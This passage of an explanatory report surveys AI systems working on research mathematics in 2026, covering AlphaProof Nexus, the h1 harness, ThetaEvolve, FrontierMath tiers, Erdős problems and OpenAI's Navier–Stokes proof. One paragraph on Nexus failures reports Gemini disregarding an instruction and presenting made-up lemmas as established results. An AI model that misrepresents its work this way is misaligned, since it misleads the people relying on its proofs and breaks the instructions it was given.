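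An audit by Firsching and colleagues also found 14 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. Four of these can't be proved as written, which limits the best possible score to 96 per cent, and three are easier than the originals. The errors are too few to explain the gap between AlphaProof and Opus 5.

### What sixteen times the search bought

Extra search alone raised the score of AlphaProof's small network by 5.6 points. An attempt with 1,000 search steps took about 0.05 TPU-hours, or 3 minutes on one chip, and an attempt with 16,000 steps took 0.8 TPU-hours, or 48 minutes. The gain was 1.4 points for each doubling of the number of steps, or about 4.7 for each tenfold increase.

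Over the whole set, the short search used 5 TPU-hours and proved about 43 statements, an average of 7 TPU-minutes each. The long search used another 75 TPU-hours and proved five or six more statements, an average of over 13 TPU-hours each.

The rate is close to the one for past IMO problems, where AlphaProof gained about 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If the rate continued, matching Opus 5's 68 per cent would take about 14,000 times as much search as the longer run, or some 11,000 TPU-hours per statement, but two measurements are too few to establish that it would.

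AlphaProof can also make better use of compute through test-time training than through more search. These runs left out test-time training, which had added about 15 points on past IMO problems, so a 3-billion-parameter network could probably score higher than 48.7 per cent on the solved set.

### No successes on the open set, at first

Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus all scored zero on the open set in their first runs, which used modest budgets. Nexus scored 66 per cent on the solved set, so a high score on statements with known proofs did not guarantee solving even one open conjecture in a hundred.

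The zeros don't rule out rare successes, and some of the problems were solvable. Seventeen of the 100 have since changed status. Thirteen now have a formal proof, one follows from another newly settled conjecture, and three turned out to be already settled in the literature.

AlphaProof also regularly attempts statements throughout the collection. People who inspect the results mostly find mistakes in the statements rather than new theorems. For example, a draft of one Erdős problem required certain infinite graphs to need exactly a given number of colours, but the original paper said at most that number. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, which exposed the error.

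Small provers are useful for finding statements with a missing condition, because such statements often have short disproofs, which a search of a few thousand steps is good at finding. A correctly stated conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove is much less likely to have a short proof.

### A large planner and a small prover

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaProof Nexus gives AlphaProof a narrower task. Gemini 3.1 Pro plans a proof and writes it in Lean, marking any gaps with "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile. AlphaProof then tries to fill each gap and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure.

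Erdős Problem 125 shows how this works. Take the numbers that are sums of distinct powers of 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and the numbers that are sums of distinct powers of 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). Now add any number from the first list to any number from the second. Do the results always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N becomes? The question had been open since 1996. One run went as follows:

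1. Gemini decided that the answer was no and wrote an outline with four gaps.
2. AlphaProof filled three of them in ten minutes. It failed on the fourth, which contained the main claim.
3. Gemini judged that this gap was too large and divided it. It would first show that some powers of 3 come very close to powers of 4, and then that the sums leave large gaps at those scales.
4. After several more rounds of editing by Gemini, AlphaProof filled all the remaining gaps in under three minutes.

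AlphaProof proved much of the argument, but Gemini supplied the idea of comparing nearly equal powers. Gemini also identified the part that was too hard for AlphaProof and found a useful way to split it. After the split, that part took only minutes to prove.

The full version of Nexus runs ten of these planners at once. They share a pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper Gemini model compares so that the planners can build on the most promising ones. This version attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Experts checked that the nine Lean statements matched the original questions.

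Those results meet the second bar, since other people had posed the problems and nobody knew the answers. Two had been open for 56 years. But their difficulty varies, and two of the nine are variants of the listed problems, including one that Erdős didn't pose himself. The figure of a few hundred dollars also excludes what Nexus spent on the 344 statements it failed to settle.

The failures suggest that dividing a problem well is harder than filling the gaps. In many failed drafts, Gemini moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words, even though it had been told not to. Other drafts relied on lemmas that Gemini had made up but described as established results.

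### How much did AlphaProof contribute?

Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran simpler versions of Nexus on the nine problems. In the simplest, Gemini wrote Lean, read the error messages and tried again, with a summary of lessons carried from one round to the next. This version had no AlphaProof and no shared pool. With 100 independent attempts per problem, it solved all nine.

None of the nine results therefore required AlphaProof, although it sometimes made them cheaper. On four of the six problems with detailed cost figures, adding AlphaProof to the simple version made little difference to cost-efficiency. It improved cost-efficiency on the other two, including Problem 125. The full version was two to five times cheaper than the simple ones on Problem 125 and one other problem, but only about half as cost-efficient on the remaining four. The full version also has the shared pool, so its savings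 can't be attributed to AlphaProof alone.

The simple version's success is more impressive because the comparison used only the nine problems that the full version had already solved. This left out any problem that the simple version might have solved and the full one missed.

Replacing the planner made far more difference than removing the prover. AlphaProof searching on its own solved none of the nine problems, and the simple version also solved none with either of two smaller Gemini models, 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same loop, with the same access to Lean, can therefore go from nine solutions to none when a weaker model does the planning. These failures don't measure what a small model can do, because Google hasn't published the two Gemini models' parameter counts, which may be much larger than 30 billion.

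The test of AlphaProof alone is the most direct evidence here on the fixed-size reading, and it counts against that reading. But AlphaProof again only searched, without training on variants of each problem. Inside Nexus, it used about 27.5 TPU-hours per problem, while the heaviest test-time training in its IMO experiments used 500 TPU-days, several hundred times as much. Training like that on an open Erdős problem would be a fairer test of whether enough compute can make up for a model's small size, though it would probably again depend on variants written by a larger model.

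### Cheap and expensive models in the same loop

Many comparisons of models are hard to interpret because the models ran in different harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and control when it continues. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by running several models in one simple harness and recording how many problems each solved at a given cost.

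The harness lets a model edit a Lean file, see the errors after each edit and search Mathlib. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks it. If the check fails, the model summarises its progress and continues from the same file until a proof passes or the money runs out. The model chooses how to divide the problem.

The cheapest model with detailed results was DeepSeek's V4 Flash. It is cheap to run because only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters are active, but its total size is more than nine times this report's limit for a small model. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100 and, where available, the spending per problem. FATE-X is a set of algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam.

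| Model in h1 | Solved set of Formal Conjectures | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64 at $4.89 | 43 at $14.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73 at $150 | 81 at $113 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 | 90 at $38 |

V4 Flash solved 64 problems in the solved set, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's frontier model, solved 78. On FATE-X, V4 Flash solved fewer than half as many problems as Sol. The solved set may hide much of the difference between the models because it includes 50 supporting statements as well as 50 research results. A model that proved every supporting statement would need only 14 research results to score 64, but 28 to score 78.

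V4 Flash solved 50 of the statements with a limit of less than $0.30 per problem, and 14 more with roughly sixteen times the spending. AlphaProof solved only between five and six more when its search was increased sixteenfold. Reading error messages and revising a proof may be a better use of compute than widening a search. But V4 Flash also has nearly 100 times as many parameters as AlphaProof, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

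AlphaProof also compares poorly on price. Tsoukalas and colleagues put 27.5 TPU-hours at about $60. At that rate, AlphaProof's longer search cost about $1.75 per statement, while V4 Flash could match its score for under $0.30. The shorter search cost about $0.11 per statement, which was still good value for a score of 43 per cent. These figures mix chip prices with the price of a commercial service, so only large differences are meaningful.

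The harness greatly affects the results. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 undergraduate competition problems. AxProverBase, an earlier and simple harness that made the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of errors, solved 18 with the same model and limit. A cheap model's low score may therefore be partly due to its harness, and a better harness could improve a small model's results without any change to its parameters.

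### Eight open problems from 236 attempts

Moalla and colleagues also tried 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures and settled eight, or 3.4 per cent. All eight proofs came from h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol. They meet the second bar, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed Sol's size, and V4 Flash wasn't used for any of them.

One of the eight concerns how fast the van der Waerden numbers grow. The kth number, W(k), is the smallest N for which colouring each of the numbers from 1 to N red or blue always produces k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. For example, W(3) is 9. Sol proved that W(k)/2ᵏ tends to infinity, so W(k) grows faster than 2ᵏ.

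Some apparent solutions only showed that the problem had been stated incorrectly, as had also happened with AlphaProof. Mathematicians had proved the Poincaré conjecture years earlier, but one run disproved the Lean version because it was missing a condition.

The study also has new evidence on AlphaProof's role in Nexus. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro without AlphaProof, h1 attempted six of the nine Erdős problems. On five of them, a single long attempt succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. The full Nexus system succeeded 76 per cent of the time, at $317 per success. On Problem 125, all sixteen h1 attempts failed when Lean timed out, so that problem remains the strongest evidence for using a specialised prover.

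V4 Flash's results on known mathematics are a poor guide to how it would do on these problems. It scored 64 per cent on the solved set, but Nexus scored 66 per cent on that set and then failed on every problem in the open set. These scores don't measure the step that makes an open problem hard.

### Cheap provers for someone else's plan

A cheap model can do much of the routine proving in a larger project. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a frontier model decides what needs proving and passes individual lemmas to cheaper models. The frontier model is not allowed to write proofs itself.

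Seven models were tested as possible provers, with one attempt at each of 52 lemmas that already had proofs. V4 Flash proved 47 at $0.04 per proof, and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 49 at $0.53. On the 13 lemmas with the longest original proofs, V4 Flash proved 10 and Opus proved 12. The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the models, but V4 Flash cost about one-thirteenth as much per proof as Opus.

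These lemmas suit a cheap model very well, because somebody had already stated them correctly and proved everything they depended on.

The advantage of this division of labour may not last. A team used Fuse for several months to translate a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture into Lean. (The conjecture is about how much space a set must take up if it contains a line segment in every direction.) In the last two weeks, one researcher finished the work outside Fuse by directing two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Asher and colleagues concluded that groups of unsupervised frontier agents had become more effective than agents guided by people. They didn't run a controlled comparison of these agents with small provers, so the older arrangement could still be cheaper.

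### Conjectures about sequences

Solve rates are much higher on open problems that have received less attention. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work that lists sequences of whole numbers and observations about them. Gemini had selected and formalised these conjectures for the Nexus project. Models could prove or disprove each conjecture, using Lean and ordinary programming tools within a spending limit.

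| System | $50 limit, all 492 | $200 limit, random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 29% |

A dash marks a test that a model didn't take or a score not given here. AlphaProof Nexus had earlier solved 44 of the 492, or 9 per cent, at a similar cost per success. The newer models did better with a much simpler harness and no specialised prover. They were also released at least two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the harness can't explain the whole improvement.

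One of the conjectures is that when each of 1², 2², 3² and so on up to n² is divided by n, the remainders never add up to more than (n² − 1)/2. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the limit is 12. A model proved the conjecture for every n, using fairly advanced number theory, at a cost of $86. Large calculations disproved other conjectures by finding counterexamples.

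The solve rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200. If that trend held for Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would need about thirty times the budget, or more than $6,000 per conjecture, to match Fable 5's 44 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash is cheaper than the leading models, but Google hasn't disclosed its size either. None of the reported models is known to be small, so the results can't show what solve rate a model with 4 or 8 billion parameters would start from.

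These results meet only the lower end of the second bar. The selection excluded famous problems, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of the conjectures. For nearly half of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence listed no links or references. Adamczewski thought most had probably received little attention. Some translations may also contain errors that make the problems easier, because nobody reviewed all 492.

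These conjectures are easy enough to be a good test for small models. A small model might solve a few of the 492, and researchers could then measure whether more training or search increased that number.

### A small model that trains while it searches

Small models have their strongest results on problems where the task is to construct an object that a program can score, rather than to prove a general statement. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, works on such problems by having large models write programs that construct the objects. It keeps the best programs and has the models improve them.

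*ThetaEvolve* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, used the same approach with a single open model of 8 billion parameters. It also trained the model with RL during the search, rewarding it for programs that produced better objects. The compute went into test-time training without changing the parameter count, so this work fits the fixed-size reading.

One of its problems, the first autocorrelation inequality, concerns functions f that are never negative and are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. For each number t, we can integrate f(x) · f(t − x) over all x. The problem is to determine how small the largest of these integrals can be when divided by the square of the area under f.

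A constant function of height 1 has an area of 1/2, and its largest integral is also 1/2. Dividing 1/2 by 1/4 gives 2. The best possible value is therefore at most 2, and a better function lowers this upper bound. The successive bounds were:

| System | Model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Gemini models | 1.5053 |
| AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | Gemini models | 1.5032 |
| ThetaEvolve, November 2025 | 8 billion parameters | 1.5031 |
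| TTT-Discover, January 2026 | 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion active | 1.5029 |

*ThetaEvolve* also improved on an AlphaEvolve result for fitting 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It raised the sum from 2.63586 to 2.63598.

The improvements are tiny, but they are real progress on problems that others had posed, so they partly meet the second bar. The exact answer to the autocorrelation problem remains unknown, because a better function gives only an upper bound. Settling the problem would also require a matching lower bound, which is a proof that no function can go below that value.

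Runs with RL consistently did better than the same search without it, and the trained model also made faster progress on some problems it hadn't practised on. This is the best evidence so far that training compute can help a model of fixed size get further on an open problem. As with most strong small models, though, some of the ability came from a larger model, DeepSeek's R1.

Its autocorrelation record lasted about two months. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, introduced TTT-Discover, which also trains a model during the search. Its training favours the single best result over a good average, since a record needs only one success. TTT-Discover used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is not a small model. It lowered the autocorrelation bound further and lowered the upper bound in an Erdős problem about overlapping sets from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The two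 systems differ in both model and method, so the new record doesn't show how much the extra parameters helped.

The main obstacle small models face in proving conjectures is that a failed proof usually earns no reward. Construction problems avoid this because even a poor function gets a score, and a slightly better one gets a better score, so RL can learn from the first working program onwards. But most open problems, as Adamczewski points out, call for a proof of a general statement and have no object that a program could score.

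## Did scaling up the whole recipe reach research mathematics?

Frontier systems reached the second bar in 2026, when they settled open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, apparently including two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The scaled-recipe reading predicted this outcome, but its explanation may be wrong. It is hard to establish how much of the progress came from scaling, because the developers haven't published the models' sizes or training compute, and they changed data, methods, tools and budgets at the same time.

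### Hard problems with secret answers

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems, tests whether a model meets the first bar. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

At the tier's launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, and then also solved the last problem that no AI had managed, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Two scores from the months between come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

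| Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, leaving 43 of the original 50. If the answer key had been wrong for all 19 of those problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 per cent on the original set. Some of the jump from 38 to 97.6 per cent therefore probably came from these changes. GPT-5.5, an intermediate model, scored about 72.5 per cent on the corrected set, according to the newsletter abvx.

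OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the statements and solutions of 28 Tier 4 problems, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of one, solving 25 per cent of those 28 problems and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. But the samples are small, and the comparison doesn't cover Astra, a later model.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős studied how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the maximum is five pairs, formed by two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

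On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems, and within weeks they substantially improved the result.

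The original proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain. A paper can cite such a theorem in one line, while Lean requires a proof from first principles.

In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said Claude Fable 5 had helped him discover. (The conjecture is about when one polynomial map can undo another.) On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased version of Astra, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company said each cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

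### Sixty-eight open problems at a fixed price

Terence Tao made a similar complaint in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He said that companies announce successes but not failures, and that outsiders often can't tell what a result cost or how much human help went into it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tried to supply the missing evidence. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős problems, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026. He wanted the hardest and most interesting ones, and included a problem only if a human solution would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

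Bloom had earlier criticised the use of his website as a test of AI. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. He made an exception for three famous problems, including unit distance, and called their solution a watershed. He roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems as significant as those on his list.

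Each model got one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and access to Lean, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Astra settled two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings. Counting all attempts, it settled five:

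| Problem | Outcome | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest on the website. Erdős thought of it in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two work, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give sixteen different sums (counting the empty selection). But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set could be smaller than the largest of equally many powers of two by at most some constant factor. Astra proved that, with enough numbers, it can be smaller by any factor.

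Extra attempts, which used more compute at answering time, settled more problems but at a higher cost per problem. The main run cost roughly $20,000 and settled two problems, or $10,000 each. All attempts together cost more than $220,000 and settled five, or about $44,000 each. A further 56 problems each had between two and five completed attempts, and all 172 of these attempts failed. If Astra's chance of success had been 5 per cent per attempt, the probability of 172 failures would have been about 1 in 7,000. At 1 per cent, it would have been nearly one in five. Most of these problems were therefore probably well out of Astra's reach at such budgets, though many more attempts might still have solved some.

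The test may underestimate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes writing it in Lean. The test also went out of date quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 17 include Astra's five. Only solutions from the official fixed-budget runs count towards a model's score.

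Testing a small model on these problems would reveal little for now. Four frontier models scored zero, so a zero from the small model would not show how far behind them it was.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A real fluid can't, so the equations would stop describing real fluids at that point.

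A proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that the equations do allow it. The fluid begins at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms that gets thinner and faster without limit, while its total energy stays finite. The work took less than a week:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and some easier questions. They used a model that was still in training.
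2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found that these can break down too.
3. OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model.
4. Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
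5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof. Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking it in Lean.

The Clay Institute's official description of the problem has four statements, and proving any one of them resolves it. In the first two, the motion stays smooth when no outside force acts. OpenAI's agents proved the other two in Lean, in which the motion can break down and a smooth outside force is allowed. Nobody yet knows whether the motion can break down without a force. As with the Riemann Hypothesis, people have to check that the formal statement matches the official wording.

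Human mathematicians had already done much of the work. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had realised that an often-overlooked part of the equations might be enough to make them break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge took up this approach using Anthropic's models, and in August they proved that the Euler equations break down when a force acts. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of OpenAI products had helped to improve its models.

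When OpenAI announced the result, nobody outside the company had verified it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted. Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denied, and the dispute over credit continued into the autumn. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize.

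### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same internal model, in 372 groups of related results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a Scientific American article reporting that, according to OpenAI, almost every result came from a single agent and a single prompt. OpenAI also says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

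Some of the 372 results are only partial progress, so the number of problems fully solved is smaller. According to OpenAI, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the model also failed on thousands of other problems. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the model made progress on no more than about 16 per cent of the problems it tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the failures too. Without them, nobody can tell whether the successes were spread across mathematics or concentrated in a few easy areas.

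OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the 722 released.

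That is a minimum, because mathematicians have had time to read only a fraction of the papers. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

In November, Alpöge and Claude produced a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. The frontier record at the second bar therefore no longer depends on one company or on obscure problems.

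### How much of this does compute explain?

OpenAI's executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried, which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. About 130 billion of those tokens went into Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at the same prices.

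However, the amount of text can't have been decisive. Our 4-billion-parameter model could write 130 billion tokens with about 10²¹ FLOP, excluding the compute for reading the other agents' messages. That is less than a hundredth of the compute needed to pre-train it on 8 trillion tokens. If the amount of text were enough, a small model could have produced the proof with relatively little compute, which is hard to believe given that AlphaProof failed on all nine of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved.

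The move from the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes doesn't isolate the effect of using a hundred times as many agents either. Between the two proofs, OpenAI also updated the model, gave the agents a solution to a related problem and pooled ideas between groups. Any of these changes might have been essential, and OpenAI hasn't reported a run that left one out.

The fixed-price Erdős test is more informative because every model had the same problems, tools and budget. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so $300 bought about half as many. Astra still settled two problems, while Sol settled none. Neither more test-time tokens nor a better harness can explain that difference, so something about the model itself had improved. But two successes against none is a small difference, and Sol had only one attempt at each problem, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

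A model can be better without using more training compute. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was much better at mathematics. OpenAI may have trained Astra with far more compute than it used for Sol, or with better problems, better checkers or more efficient RL. Outsiders can't tell which, and Astra's higher price is only weak evidence that it is larger.

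To separate these causes, a developer would have to vary them one at a time. Suppose a laboratory has an old and a new training method, trains a model with each, and then does the same again with ten times the compute. The four models attempt the same 100 open problems with the same tools and test-time budget:

| Training compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 5 solved | 20 solved |
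| Ten times as much | 15 solved | 60 solved |

A company that publishes only the first and last of these models will report a rise from 5 to 60 problems solved. The extra compute accounts for 10 of the 55 additional problems if it is added to the old method and 40 if it is added to the new one. Its share is therefore 18 or 73 per cent, depending on which change comes first. No single figure is correct, because the two changes together add more than the sum of what each adds alone.

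A real experiment would need more than four models, because "compute" covers both a larger model and more training, and "method" covers the choice of data, the RL recipe and the checker. The laboratory would also have to train each version several times to see how much the results vary by chance. It would have to choose the problems in advance, report every failure, and use problems whose solutions appeared after the models' training data ended.

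Controlled comparisons are affordable with small models, as Khatri and colleagues showed by using 400,000 GPU-hours on RL. They would be prohibitively expensive at the frontier, where a single training run can take more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Laboratories therefore run them on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, but that extrapolation is the step in dispute.

The record does at least establish that reasoning models trained with RL, whose developers could increase everything at once, went from competition problems to famous conjectures in about two years. The recipe's basic design did not limit them to known answers, as some critics of RL might have expected it to. They also got there sooner than Jacob Hilton's 2025 forecast of four to eight years might have suggested, although the system he described would be considerably more reliable than Astra was on Bloom's 68 problems.

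### Solving problems and finding them

Mathematicians disagree about whether any system has reached the third bar, choosing questions and building theory. Adamczewski and Bloom say explicitly that their test covers only solving problems. They cite Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key lemmas should say than to prove them. By that account, much of the research on an Erdős problem is already done by the time the problem is stated.

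Erdős problems may suit AI for other reasons. Many have short statements that translate easily into Lean, and a system that can try hundreds of problems with little effort has an advantage on the neglected ones. In an interview with Epoch AI before the unit distance result, Litt also described models as stronger in some areas of mathematics than others. Models were better than he was at proving inequalities, where training data is plentiful and a short program can explore the possibilities. In algebraic geometry, they mostly found a closely related result in the literature and took one or two steps beyond it.

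Litt also said in that interview that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as an easy or middling Olympiad problem, and that models hadn't succeeded where a problem demanded creativity. Results since May have clearly made the first judgement outdated, and probably the second. His explanation of the remaining gap may hold up longer. He doubted that mathematics was special, and thought the main obstacle was that no model could do a task that takes a person six months. In his experience, new techniques come from working on a problem for that long. He wasn't sure if time was all that was needed, but he expected models to do good mathematical research around the time they could handle six-month software projects.

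Other mathematicians judge a proof by how much people learn from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought that the manuscript could help the field after serious rewriting, but that people couldn't learn much from it in its present form. People took up the ideas in another AI proof, the unit distance proof, within days. A later model might also rewrite the Navier–Stokes manuscript well, so its obscurity doesn't show a limit on what machines can do. Still, a correct proof of a famous conjecture can contribute much less to mathematics if its discoverers can't explain it.

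Michael Douglas of Harvard is much more enthusiastic. He thought the October release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics and was more important than the Navier–Stokes proof, Infobae reported. The strongest hint that models are beginning to meet the third bar also comes from that release. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with them. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked.

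Posing good questions is harder, though. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae. Mathematicians may later value some of the others, as they did many of Erdős's questions.
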